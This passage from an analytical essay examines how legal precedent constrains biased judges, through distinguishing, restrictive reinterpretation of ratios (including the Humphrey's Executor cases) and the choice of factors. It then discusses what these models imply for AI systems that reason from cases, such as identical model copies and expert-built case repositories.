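Fernandez and Ponzetto's main historical evidence is the gradual growth of manufacturers' liability in the United States. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), now considered a turning point, Judge Cardozo stressed continuity with a decision from 1852. The move to strict liability then took until the 1960s. This pattern fits a rising cost of change, but the law may instead have changed slowly because judges' views did. Fernandez and Ponzetto report that strict liability was a minority view in 1944 and had prevailed by 1965.

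A larger body of evidence is less encouraging. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traces the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial harm, through 461 state appeal decisions in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. The law did not settle over that period, and it developed differently in different states. These results don't refute Fernandez and Ponzetto's model, which allows for permanent fluctuation, but they give little support to the hope that 35 years of correction by other judges will bring a rule close to the best one.

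It is also unclear how much effort a skilled judge needs to justify a departure from precedent. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that US Supreme Court justices have for generations been better at announcing the importance of precedent than at being constrained by it. Judges who cannot overrule a precedent may need more effort to justify departing from it.

### Combining the values of many people

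Horty's defence of precedent also relies on having many decision-makers, but it does not require that there be a correct answer for the law to approach. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* justifies precedent as a form of social coordination. Horty presents the shared priority ordering as a sensible way to combine individuals' values, but does not claim that it is the only or best one.

On this view, Jack isn't necessarily wrong to draw a distinction that reflects his own priorities. If he cares more about homework than Jo does, the household has reason to let his values shape some of its decisions, just as hers shape others.

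But the ordering records Jack's ranking in the same way whether it expresses his values or only his wish for a quiet evening. In the second case, a comparison that doesn't reflect either parent's values binds the household. Horty's argument therefore better justifies giving weight to people's differing values than to motivated reasoning.

The priority ordering also handles bias differently from Fernandez and Ponzetto's model, in which every judge can pull the same rule back towards the average. In the reason model, the first decision on a comparison settles it. If Jack is too strict about homework and Jo is too lenient about football matches, their biases may balance across the household's rules, but a child whose request depends on homework still faces a rule that is too strict.

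Taking decisions one at a time does avoid a problem with group votes. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) explain that a group's reasons may be logically impossible to reconcile with its outcome. Suppose an owner must pay only if his dog was dangerous and he was careless. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the danger, and another only the carelessness. Each point has a majority of two to one, but a majority also thinks the owner should not pay. A judge who wants a particular outcome could then press the others to vote on the separate points or on the outcome itself, whichever favors her. Horty's procedure requires each new decision to fit the earlier ones, so such conflicts don't build up in the case base, but the ordering depends on who decided first.

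The judges also need a reason to respect decisions they dislike. *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) explains this as a trade. Suppose two judges take turns hearing dog cases, and the first prefers a cut-off of 0.25 and the second 0.75. If they agree on 0.5, the first must excuse the owner of a dog with a score of 0.3, which she barely minds because the case is so close to her own cut-off. In return, the second must charge the owner of a dog with a score of 0.7, which matters much more to the first judge than to him. Both can gain, and the paper identifies conditions under which the judges will keep to the compromise without being forced to.

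### Reasons, burdens and appeals

In practice, distinguishing is costly partly because it requires stating the distinction. Fernandez and Ponzetto quote the legal scholar Julius Stone, "the need to justify promotes justifiability", meaning that judges choose rules that are easier to defend. Other people can also answer a stated reason. Steilen (2011), in *The Democratic Common Law*, describes the common law as a public process in which lawyers exchange reasons with the court. If Jack has to tell Max that the homework is what matters, Max can point out that he has none due until Friday.

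This duty usually burdens judges who depart from a precedent more than judges who follow it. In the dog example, a judge who favours victims can leave the first rule alone and write very little, even though the rule is biased towards victims. To restrain her too, courts would have to explain why they reject a distinction that one side has proposed, not only why they accept one.

A burden of proof would go further. The party who wants to escape the precedent would have to show that the difference matters, and the judge would follow the precedent if she remained in doubt. Suppose Jack would think it 50 percent likely that unfinished homework justifies a different decision if he had no stake in the answer, but his wish for a quiet evening raises this to 65 percent. If the household requires 75 percent, he has to let Max stay up. But a stronger wish might raise his estimate to 80 percent, and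 an impartial parent who was 70 percent sure would also have to follow the precedent. The burden therefore stops weak biases but also blocks some honest distinctions, and it relies on the judge's own report of her confidence, which her preference has already affected.

An appeal takes the decision away from that judge, but it helps only if the appeal judges have different preferences. Suppose three appeal judges uphold a biased distinction whenever at least two share the trial judge's bias. If half of all judges lean each way, the distinction survives half the time. If 80 percent lean the same way as the trial judge, it survives about 90 percent of the time.

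The correction also has to bind the court below. Gabriel Broughton points out that, overruling aside, the usual model of precedent lets a court modify a superior court's precedents as freely as its own. He argues that a model must treat the two differently to capture US doctrine. If a trial judge could narrow an appeal court's correction as easily as her own past rulings, she could avoid it in the next case by finding another difference.

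A judge may hesitate to draw a distinction if it will bind her later. This partly restrained the airline adjudicator, whose sympathies kept shifting between the two sides. It would not restrain an adjudicator who always favours the airline, because each distinction she draws to help the airline commits her to rulings she will want to make anyway.

Even a judge who cares about the future may not be restrained for long. *Why Stare Decisis?* models successive courts that weigh a tempting decision in today's case against a tougher one that would guide later courts. Once precedents are very likely to impose the tougher decision on future courts, a court gains little by adding another precedent but is as tempted as ever, and the precedents stop evolving.

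### One reasoner and its copies

All of this depends on decision-makers differing from one another. The models describe courts with many judges, so we can only infer what they imply for a single reasoner or for many copies of one AI system. This matters for proposals such as the robot childminder in Canavotto's *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023). If many parents make the decisions, the robot will learn from a mixture of values. If a thousand identical robots add their own rulings to a shared case base, the priority ordering may reflect the leanings of only one contributor.

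In Fernandez and Ponzetto's formula, a single reasoner's average preference is its own preference. Suppose every decision-maker is a copy that prefers a cut-off of 0.75, and they inherit one of 0.5. With *c* at 3, the rule moves nine-tenths of the way to 0.75 within eight decisions, and nothing moves it back. If the copies sometimes answer the same question differently, the random variation will tend to cancel out, but the shared leaning will remain. An appeal from one copy to three others has the same weakness. The copies also have no opposing preferences to trade over, so the bargain Cameron and colleagues describe gives them no reason to respect a precedent they dislike.

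The rule changes faster when arguments take less effort to write. A judge may spend days on an opinion, while a language model can produce a fluent one in seconds. If *c* falls from 3 to 0.1, the first decision alone moves the rule about 91 percent of the way. The effort of writing then hardly restrains the reasoner, but requiring reasons may still help if someone else checks them and can reject them.

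Low costs can also reduce errors. In the dog example, a second judge who shared the first one's bias would not add evidence about crowdedness at a cost of 0.05. An otherwise identical judge who could distinguish at no cost would add it, and the error rate would fall from about 31 percent to about 20 percent. But nine-tenths of the errors would still hurt owners, as before, because more precise rules do not remove a bias that every decision-maker shares.

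People who run such a system could make distinctions harder to make from outside. A quota would probably work badly, because it treats a small change the same as a large one. Fernandez and Ponzetto show that when all changes are equally hard, a judge who makes one goes all the way to the rule she prefers. It would fit their model better to estimate how many possible cases would come out differently under a distinction, and to require more review as that number grows. The reviewers would need to be people or systems with different leanings, since copies of the system that drew a distinction would tend to approve it.

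## Narrowing the old case instead of marking the new one

A judge can avoid a precedent by holding that its ratio depended on a further fact, which the new case lacks. This restrictive reinterpretation doesn't require her to find anything new in the case before her. It is a particular problem for the reason model, because if later courts are allowed to rewrite a stated reason, it may not bind them at all.

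### An assistance dog without a leash

Mullins illustrates the move with the passenger who won because her dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. Suppose another passenger brings an unleashed assistance dog that presents the same safety or hygiene risk. The earlier ratio covers him, and the airline has no reasons on its side beyond those outweighed in the earlier case, so the reason model requires a decision for the passenger.

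A judge who prefers the airline can point out that the first dog was on a leash and hold that the earlier decision rested on both the leash and the dog's assistance status. That ratio does not cover a loose dog, so she may decide for the airline while still accepting that the first passenger deserved to win.

An impartial judge might do the same, since a loose dog is harder to keep away from other passengers. Mullins also gives a real example from English law, which once held that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. In 1939 the House of Lords avoided this doctrine by reinterpreting the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

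A court could instead treat the missing leash as a new factor for the airline, which would make this an ordinary case of distinguishing. Mullins finds that attractive for the dog but doubts that it works everywhere. A court that knew nothing about a leash would have to assume there was none. Also, the absence of a factor that helps one side does not always help the other. In a trade-secrets case, for example, a plaintiff gains if the defendant bribed an employee, but a defendant gets no credit for having bribed nobody.

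Counting every missing strength as a new weakness would also let a court distinguish a precedent whenever the new case lacked anything that had favoured the earlier winner. Courts have that much freedom only under the result model. According to Mullins, Broughton has shown that a very plausible way of adding such negative factors turns the reason model into the result model.

### A century of rereading

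The US Supreme Court has several times reinterpreted its own precedents on whether Congress may protect officials from dismissal by the President. The opinions in its latest decision on the issue, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), trace the question back to *Myers v. United States* (1926). In *Myers*, the Court held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and wrote in broad terms about the President's power to remove executive officers.

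Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court unanimously held that President Roosevelt had unlawfully fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. To uphold that limit, the Court narrowed *Myers* to "the narrow point actually decided", that the President could remove a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It based its decision on the character of the FTC, which it described as a body of experts whose work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and involved no part of the executive power.

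The Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* in turn. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Supreme Court (2020) considered a financial regulator whose single director had the same protection. The majority read the 1935 decision as covering a body of several experts, balanced between the parties and serving staggered terms, which performed only quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial functions and supposedly had no executive power. The Bureau did not fit this description, and the Court struck down the director's protection by five votes to four.

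Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenting justices, rejected the majority's view that the President may generally fire officials, with two "grudgingly applied" exceptions. She also doubted that the 1935 ruling had depended on a belief that the FTC lacked executive power. She found it implausible that a court that included Louis Brandeis and Benjamin Cardozo had misunderstood what the FTC did. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the narrow reading but called the foundation of *Humphrey's Executor* "nonexistent" and urged the Court to revisit it.

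Both readings have some basis in the 1935 opinion. The Court described the FTC as having no executive power, so the later majority could claim to be relying on that description. But the Court also held that "the character of the office" would decide later cases, without settling which of the FTC's features made up that character. Each additional feature that a later court treats as essential reduces the number of agencies the precedent protects.

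In 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners without citing a cause the statute recognised. The trial court considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The appeal court refused to suspend the trial court's ruling because the Supreme Court had already answered the exact question. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that later cases had "all but limited" the precedent to its facts. In his view, it now stood only for the observation that the President need not control an agency with no executive power. He added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

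Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the later cases had left the precedent in place. In *Seila Law*, three members of the majority had suggested that Congress could solve the problem by giving the Bureau several members, like the FTC. Roberts accused her of defending a version of *Humphrey's Executor* that does not exist, because she gave so little weight to its statement about executive power. Each side thought the other had rewritten the ratio, the majority by adding conditions and the dissent by leaving one out.

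These cases show that either side can use the technique. The Court used it against presidential power in 1935 and in favour of it in 2020. In *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism*, Shane proposed using it against presidential power again, arguing that a future Court could adopt Kagan's dissent by limiting *Seila Law* to its facts. The cases do not show that the justices began with the outcomes they wanted, since their disagreement about how much control the Constitution gives the President could explain their votes.

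### Distinguishing or overruling

Karl Llewellyn explained to law students how a court can narrow an old case while claiming to respect precedent. In a passage that Mullins quotes, Llewellyn treats the stated ratio as the rule of the case only at first sight. A later court can invoke the principle that no judge has power to decide what is not before him, reexamine the facts of the old case, and hold that the ruling extends no further than those facts. At the extreme, this confines the case to its particular facts. A judge could argue this way that the first airline court had no power to decide about loose dogs, because the only dog before it was leashed.

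Legal theorists disagree about how to classify the move:

- Lamond treats it as the second common way of distinguishing, and thinks that for most purposes it does not matter whether people call it reinterpretation.
- Horty calls it "negative distinguishing" and argues that it is really an implied overruling.
- Richard Re, who studies the practice in US courts, thinks a court may choose a reasonable but second-best reading of a precedent if the precedent is ambiguous. If it is clear, narrowing it amounts to partial overruling and needs a special justification.

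The classification matters for trial judges, who cannot overrule precedents. They may reinterpret the dog case if Lamond is right, but not if Horty is.

Mullins sides with Horty, arguing that the two moves have opposite effects on the priority ordering. Distinguishing the crocodile case ranked assistance status above risk, and rereading the dog case removes that ranking. This leaves the weaker claim that assistance status and a leash together outweigh risk, which already followed from the original ratio.

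Mullins proves that this holds generally. A restrictive reinterpretation makes the ratio longer, and any reason that contains the longer ratio also contains the shorter one. Such a reinterpretation can therefore remove rankings that the original decision supported, but it can never add any.

Narrowing old cases removes one of the few restraints on someone who keeps distinguishing precedents to suit her sympathies. The airline adjudicator switched sides from case to case, but her rulings eventually settled all nine possible disputes. If she may reread the dog case and the allergy case as resting on every fact that helped the winner, four of the nine become open again. She could then rule against a passenger she dislikes who brings an unleashed assistance dog, even though her earlier decision covers him.

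Mullins also argues that the two moves differ in how they treat the earlier court's authority. That court could settle only the dispute in front of it, so a later court does not diminish its authority by relying on a new consideration. But the first airline court considered a leashed assistance dog and held that assistance status was enough without the leash. A later court that requires both a leash and assistance status is overriding that judgment. Mullins therefore calls restrictive reinterpretation a constrained form of overruling.

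Llewellyn's principle starts from the same premise, that a court decides only what is before it, but leads to the opposite conclusion. The dispute is about what the first court did when it left out the leash. If it decided that a leash was unnecessary, a later court that rereads the case contradicts it. If it had no occasion to think about loose dogs, the later court is only declining to extend its words to them. Readers often can't tell from a published opinion which of these happened.

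The worry about bias also gives a reason to let later courts reread precedents. A court that may state its ratio in any terms it likes can write one broad enough to decide thousands of later disputes, and a judge who always favours passengers has a motive to do so. Rupert Cross and J. W. Harris, in their treatise on English precedent, regard later courts' power to interpret a precedent as an important check on the court that set it. Taking stated reasons at face value would restrain a biased judge in a later case, but only by giving more power to a biased judge who sets the precedent.

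Re's test is meant to keep this check while limiting its abuse, but it relies on judges to recognise ambiguity honestly. Mullins notes that it is often hard to tell an ambiguous precedent from a clear one, and that English courts still rarely state the ratio expressly. A judge who dislikes a precedent will probably be quicker to find it ambiguous.

Courts can also create the ambiguity. In *Slaughter*, Roberts listed five competing accounts of which agencies *Humphrey's Executor* protected, as evidence that nobody knew how to apply the precedent. Sotomayor answered that the rule had been stable for decades and blamed the confusion on the Supreme Court's own recent emergency orders. If she is right, a court can unsettle a precedent and then cite the uncertainty as a reason to narrow or abandon it.

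### How far rereading can go

Mullins's model limits how a court can reread an old case. The new ratio must contain everything in the old one, and every fact in it must have been present in the old case and have favoured the winner. Suppose a judge wants to rule for another passenger whose animal is a safety risk. She cannot reread the crocodile case as a victory for the man with the crocodile. She also cannot reread it as resting on both the risk and his failure to give notice, because he had given notice.

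Under these restrictions, rereading one precedent can never release a court from a decision that the result model requires. Suppose a new case has every strength that the earlier winner had and no new factor on the other side. Any permitted rereading uses only the earlier winner's strengths, so the new ratio still covers the case. The earlier court already treated those strengths as outweighing everything on the other side, so the court must reach the same outcome. For example, another passenger with a leashed assistance dog that presents the same risk will win, however the judge rereads the first case.

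This helps explain why the Court overruled the 1935 case in 2026. Adding details about the FTC's structure to the 1935 ratio would not have helped the President, because the FTC still had several members, staggered terms and a limit on members from one party. The Government argued that the FTC had gained powers since 1935, which would have been an ordinary ground for distinguishing the case. Sotomayor replied that the 1935 commission could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions.

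The majority relied on the FTC's present powers, but it also endorsed a 1988 decision's remark that the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. If all executive power must answer to the President, Humphrey himself should have lost. That would reverse the outcome of the old case, which no permitted rereading can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* accordingly describes the decision as an overruling, which probably ends for-cause removal protection at similar commissions.

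Above the minimum, however, rereading can remove everything that the stated reason contributed. Mullins shows this with a second dog case, in which the passenger had bought a separate ticket for an unleashed assistance dog. That court also decided for the passenger because the dog was an assistance dog. Both precedents now require a decision for the passenger whose assistance dog has neither a leash nor a ticket, but the judge can avoid them by rereading each in a different way.

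| Case | On a leash? | Separate ticket? | Stated reason | Reason after rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistance dog | Yes | No | Assistance status | Assistance status and leash |
| Second assistance dog | No | Yes | Assistance status | Assistance status and ticket |
| New assistance dog | No | No | Not yet decided | |

As the judge rereads them, neither ratio covers the new dog. Both earlier passengers still win, and the case base stays consistent. But the judge has avoided following two decisions that agreed with each other and that both covered her case before she reread them.

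If courts narrow every precedent this way without limit, each ratio will eventually contain every fact that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then imposes exactly the same constraints as the result model, so the reasons earlier courts chose would no longer affect what later courts must do.

Narrowing a precedent can greatly reduce the range of cases it covers. Suppose ten recognised factors can favour the winner, four of them were present in the precedent, and the court relied on one. The one-factor ratio applies to 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten factors. If a later court confines the case to its facts, all four factors must be present. Each factor added to the ratio halves the number of combinations, so only 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, remain.

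Mullins does not think this makes the reason model redundant. On that model, a precedent about a leashed dog bears on a case about a loose one because the stated ratio covers both, so a judge who wants to avoid it must at least offer a rereading, whereas on the result model the precedent has no bearing. Mullins also suggests limiting the power to reread a ratio to courts that may overrule. The collapse would then matter less, since those courts can already free themselves from a precedent. Trial judges, for whom avoiding a precedent matters most, would still have to accept a clear ratio as stated.

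### Rereading related cases together

Mullins also considers a limit on courts that have the power to reread. A court that adds a fact to the ratio of one case would have to add the same fact to the ratio of every related case. As an example, he counts two cases as related if they share a ratio and at least one opposing factor.

The two dog cases are related because both courts relied on assistance status to outweigh a safety risk. The judge therefore cannot add the leash to the first ratio, because she would also have to add it to the second, and the second dog had no leash. She cannot add the ticket either, because the first passenger had not bought one. Since she cannot narrow either case, the passenger with the new dog wins.

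Under this rule, a court can add a fact to the ratio only if all the related cases share it. A ratio therefore becomes harder to narrow each time a court applies it in different circumstances. If each case independently had a 50 percent chance of containing some incidental fact, the chance that five related cases all contained it would be about 3 percent.

The rule would give less protection to a precedent that nobody challenges. The Supreme Court applied *Humphrey's Executor* to another commission only once, in 1958. Roberts took this as a sign that the Court had retreated from the decision. Sotomayor argued that few cases arose because the precedent was settled, and that Congress kept creating agencies that relied on it. If she is right, a precedent can shape a whole system of government and still have few related cases to protect it from a later rereading.

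A judge might also look for a broader description that fits all the related cases, such as "making suitable arrangements for the animal", which could cover both a leash and a separate ticket. If she is allowed to add that as a new factor, she can reread both dog cases in the same way and still exclude the dog with neither. She might also deny that two cases are related, since a case about safety and one about allergies would not be related under Mullins's test.

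Mullins doubts that courts should treat the requirement as a strict rule. On the view he defends, precedents bind because later courts must accept that each one was correct on its own facts. A judge who adds the leash to the first case but not the second still accepts that both were correct, since both passengers still win. Forbidding her to do this would make the shared ratio bind beyond the facts of either case.

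He prefers to see the requirement as a matter of coherence. Selective rereading would be formally permissible, but it would look opportunistic and be hard for the court to justify. The only restraint on a biased judge would then be what other people are willing to accept. This may be enough in open court, where the losing side can point to the second dog.

### Facts that come in degrees

Horty found that the reason model can also collapse without anybody rereading a precedent. This happens when the model represents facts as matters of degree, such as a person's exact age, instead of as factors that are either present or absent.

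Suppose Max had been the first to ask to stay up. He is twelve, and Jo agrees because he is nine or older, even though he hasn't finished his dinner. Emma, who is nine, then asks in the same circumstances. If being nine or older is a simple factor, Emma has it too, and Jack must let her stay up.

If the model records exact ages, Jack can reply that Emma is only nine. Being that young is a reason for bed that did not apply to Max, so Jo never weighed it and Jack may treat it as new. He could say the same about a child of ten or eleven. Jo's stated threshold of nine then has no effect, and her decision binds Jack only when a child is at least as old as Max, as the result model would require.

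This again permits the distinctions of degree that HYPO allowed. A biased reasoner could cite a slightly younger child, a slightly larger dog or a slightly shorter stay abroad, regardless of the threshold the earlier court had set.

According to Mullins, Horty first suggested separating the two models by restricting the grounds courts may give for their decisions. He later changed his view, and in 2021 proposed modifying the reason model itself so that it stays distinct from the result model even when facts come in degrees. A repair helps Emma only if it stops Jack from treating her age as a new consideration once she has passed Jo's threshold.

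Jack could still try restrictive reinterpretation. Max was twelve, so Jack might claim that Jo's decision really depended on the child being at least twelve. This would preserve Max's outcome and exclude Emma. A model that treats stated thresholds as binding therefore restrains Jack only if he may not raise the threshold afterwards.

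## Who decides which facts can count

Every limit on distinguishing discussed so far applies to a case that somebody has already described. In both the reason model and CATO's hierarchy, people choose the factors and decide which of them a case contains. Horty acknowledged this in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), explaining that his theory starts from cases whose factors someone with the necessary expertise has already identified. Mullins likewise notes that the models treat the facts and ratio of each case as "exogenously fixed", which leaves little room for disputes about either.

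Someone who wants a particular outcome can therefore obey every formal limit and still get it, because the limits apply only after she has described the case, and her preference can affect that description.

### A factor nobody had listed

If Emma repeats her request a week after Jo's ruling, and no listed factor has changed, Jack must grant it. But suppose she has spent the afternoon at a birthday party, and Jack decides that an overexcited child needs an early night. If he may add "has had an exciting day" to the list, the reason model lets him rank that factor, which Jo never weighed, above being nine.

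The addition also affects other precedents. Nobody recorded how exciting the day had been in earlier cases, because nobody thought it mattered, so they all appear to lack the new factor. Whenever a child has had an exciting day, Jack can now distinguish every earlier ruling that let a child stay up.

Those old descriptions may be incomplete. If Emma had been on a school trip on the day of the first ruling, and Jo knew it, then Jo let her stay up despite an exciting day, and Jack can't use his new factor to avoid following that ruling. A household could require anyone who adds a factor to check the past cases for it. Courts would find this harder, because judges tend to leave facts they consider irrelevant out of their opinions.

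### Doubtful facts

A biased reasoner often doesn't need a new factor. The airline adjudicator's first three decisions left her no freedom unless the list of factors grew. Suppose another passenger brings an assistance dog that poses a safety risk, and a man two rows away says dogs make him sneeze. If she finds that he has a severe allergy, her allergy case requires her to decide for the airline. If she finds that he doesn't, her earlier dog case requires her to decide for the passenger.

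She may sincerely think the allergy is severe because she dislikes the passenger, and would have thought it mild if she liked him. Either way, she follows her precedents exactly and doesn't need to distinguish any of them. Each doubtful factor also doubles the number of ways she can describe the case. Five doubtful factors allow 32 descriptions, and she needs only one under which the precedents favour her side.

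Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that precedents should also determine how much of something is enough to count, which would reduce this freedom. An earlier ruling might have held that sneezing alone is not a severe allergy. But if the man also says his eyes water, she has to decide whether that makes his case different, and her preference can affect that decision too.

### Missing information

Now suppose Max asks to stay up and nobody mentions his homework. If Jack wants a quiet evening, he may assume Max has not finished it and refuse, but if he wants company, he may assume Max has finished it and agree.

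A fixed rule for missing information can give opposite results depending on how somebody has worded the factor. One such rule, which logicians call the "closed-world assumption", treats whatever the record does not state as false. If the list says "has finished the homework", the rule makes that false, and Jack can treat Max as a child with homework left to do. If the list instead says "has left homework unfinished", that becomes false, and Jack loses his ground for refusing.

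The remedy is to distinguish the absence of a factor from the presence of its opposite. *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (Prakken, 2021) examines this difference formally. CATO's list, for example, has one factor for a plaintiff who took security measures and another for a plaintiff who took none, so a file that doesn't mention security measures need not establish either. If Jack treats homework the same way, he can't count silence about it as a new factor in favour of bed, and under the reason model Jo's ruling requires him to let Max stay up.

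However, the absence of something from a case file is sometimes good evidence that it didn't exist. If a plaintiff's file contains no nondisclosure agreement, there probably was none, because the plaintiff would have produced it. The absence of bribery from the same file is much weaker evidence, since people hide bribes. Mullins finds good support for the view that the closed-world assumption has to be assessed one factor at a time, and these examples fit that view. A legal system could make those assessments in advance. If it leaves them to the judge in each case, the judge can choose the assumption that suits her.

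### Closed and open lists

A closed list, fixed before the cases arise, would stop Jack from adding the birthday party. The adjudicator could still exaggerate an allergy, but the list would limit what she could exaggerate. An open list lets decision-makers add any factor they can justify.

The choice matters most when something new happens. Suppose a food company's customer-service chatbot reveals a secret recipe to a competitor who has asked for it in forty different ways. CATO's 26 factors come from older disputes, and none is specific to chatbots. A judge could say that the company disclosed its secret to an outsider, which favours the competitor. She could also say that the competitor obtained the recipe through deception or invasive techniques, which favours the company.

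So the closed list restrains the judge least in cases nobody foresaw when it was written. She has to stretch one of the old factors or ignore the most important fact in the dispute, and the list contains no rule for choosing between the two. Stretching a factor can also distort later cases. If she rules that persistently questioning a chatbot counts as deception, later plaintiffs may rely on her ruling when somebody merely asked a person the same question twice.

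With an open list, the judge can describe what happened accurately by adding a factor for getting secrets out of an automated system. But no precedent fixes its weight, so her preference may affect both whether she recognises the factor and what she thinks it outweighs. She may also exaggerate how new the situation is. Perhaps a chatbot that answers too freely is no different from a talkative receptionist, and the old precedents about receptionists should decide the case.

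Much then depends on who has to accept the justification. If Jack alone judges whether excitement is a good reason for an early night, the requirement will stop him only when he cannot convince himself. The household could instead require Jo's agreement, or let a new factor count only from the next request onwards. Under the second rule, Emma would stay up after her party, and Jack would gain nothing that evening by proposing the factor. The drawback is that the first person in a truly new situation gets a decision that ignores the new fact. This seems acceptable for a late bedtime, but much less so when the unlisted fact is a danger to somebody.

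### Features chosen with experts

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build systems that act ethically, face the same choice. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that learns ethical principles through dialogue with ethicists. The program begins with no list of relevant features. For each example, an ethicist names the features, states how far each is present and says which of two actions is better.

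In one set of examples, an ethicist decides whether a car should take control from its driver. The first driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The ethicist leaves him in control and names three relevant features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A later case, in which a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, adds two more features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

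GenEth also looks for contradictions. Suppose the program had recorded only the driver's autonomy and whether he was speeding. The driver on his way to hospital would look the same as one who was speeding for no good reason, although the ethicist would leave the first in control and stop the second. Anderson and Anderson argue that if both judgments are correct, the description must have left out some difference between the cases. It might be a new feature, such as the danger to the passenger, or a difference of degree, such as how far the second driver exceeded the limit.

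Adding a fact to resolve a contradiction is a sensible way to improve a description when the judgments are sound, but it also makes a biased judgment easy to rationalise. If Jack lets Emma stay up and refuses Max on identical facts, the program will report a contradiction, which Jack can remove by adding another fact about Max. He could instead admit that one of his decisions was wrong, but a parent who wants a quiet evening will probably prefer to add the fact.

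GenEth guards against motivated reasoning by relying on judgments that ethicists agree on. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. An ethicist who wanted a particular outcome would have to persuade the others, but a bias they all shared would go unnoticed. The car applies the principle that the ethicists helped produce and does not choose which features count. It therefore cannot skew the list of features, but it will lack a suitable one if it encounters something the ethicists never discussed.

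Experiments by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) suggest that much depends on how cases are described. Their system learns the weights of reasons from cases with known answers, but someone must first specify which considerations each case contains and how they bear on the possible actions. They write that this information "has to come from somewhere", perhaps from domain experts. On artificial cases with up to 50 considerations to draw on, the system identified the permissible actions about 90 to 95 percent of the time. Without learning, and with every consideration given the same weight, it was still right in 62 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how it combined the weights.

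Some of those answers would have been right by chance, and the researchers generated the cases at random, so the figures may not carry over to real disputes. But they suggest that whoever describes the cases can greatly influence the answers without controlling the weights. The system's accuracy stayed above 90 percent even when each training case had a 40 percent chance of receiving a random answer. Random errors tend to cancel out, however, unlike those of a parent who always wants a quiet evening.

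### Features from decisions and from the public

Canavotto and Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) takes the common law as its model. A machine can build up its norms from people's decisions in particular cases, so they don't have to give it a complete set of rules. Ciabattoni and colleagues say Canavotto presented this as a hybrid approach, which in machine ethics means combining explicit norms with learning.

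The approach rests on the reason model, which starts with a given set of possible factors and provides no method for adding new ones. A robot childminder that has learned from Jo and Jack would therefore need help on the evening of the birthday party. It could follow Jo's ruling until a parent says that excitement matters, which would keep its own leanings from affecting the list of factors. If it decided for itself that excitement matters, it would have the same freedom as Jack. Telephoning the parents would be safest, but would presumably interrupt their evening out.

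In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing the work among more people. They collected 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system about the law, and held six workshops in which 20 legal experts discussed what would make a response appropriate. One question came from the owner of an online game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question in which the advertisers collected nothing, collected data for themselves, or shared the data they collected with the company.

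Under the proposal, members of the public would rate possible responses to each variant. Other people would name most of the features, so it would be harder for one person to choose a feature in order to reach a result. The roles would still overlap somewhat, because members of the public may also edit the cases and add details.

The project also deals with missing information better than Jack did. Feng and colleagues regard a case that lacks key details as a weak precedent. One of their five types of response is to ask a follow-up question, such as whether the game is meant for children, so the system does not have to assume the answer.

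They place their approach in the tradition of casuistry, a case-based method of moral reasoning that theologians and lawyers used between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries. Modern scholars rejected casuistry because they thought it was easy to manipulate. The expert workshops guard against manipulation only while new cases vary in ways the experts foresaw.

Caputo raised this limit again in 2026, when Kolt and colleagues still treated repositories of past decisions as a proposal.

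### Whether a language model recognises the factors

A language model could describe the facts itself, but only if it can recognise the relevant factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, published in October 2026, looked for signs of CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models short passages about trade secrets. In one, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which is an example of the factor for taking no security measures. As a model read each passage, the researchers recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes from the text. They trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a factor was present.

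For every factor in all three models, the classifier scored a passage with the factor higher than one without it at least 99.8 percent of the time. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into thousands of separate features. A single well-chosen feature ranked the passages correctly about 95 percent of the time on average, compared with about 55 percent for five features chosen at random.

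A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages, without any language model, did nearly as well, so the activations may reflect familiar vocabulary more than legal meaning. The paper suggests testing passages with similar wording but different legal facts, such as one where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

The passages also left little doubt for a biased reader to exploit. One language model wrote them, another labelled them and a third settled disagreements, and the researchers kept only those in which the labels confirmed the intended factor. A person checked 220 of them and agreed with the labels in 217. Clear examples help test whether a model recognises a factor at all, but they cannot show how it would treat an unclear case, such as a man who sneezes near dogs.

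High scores can also hide confusion between related factors. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single sign both that a product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had actually done so. A model that confuses the two may apply the wrong precedents. A classifier for actual reverse engineering could score about 98 percent without distinguishing them, because only about one in 28 of its negative examples is a passage about the possibility. Classifiers using the full activations scored higher, so the activations must contain enough information to separate most of these passages from those about actual reverse engineering.

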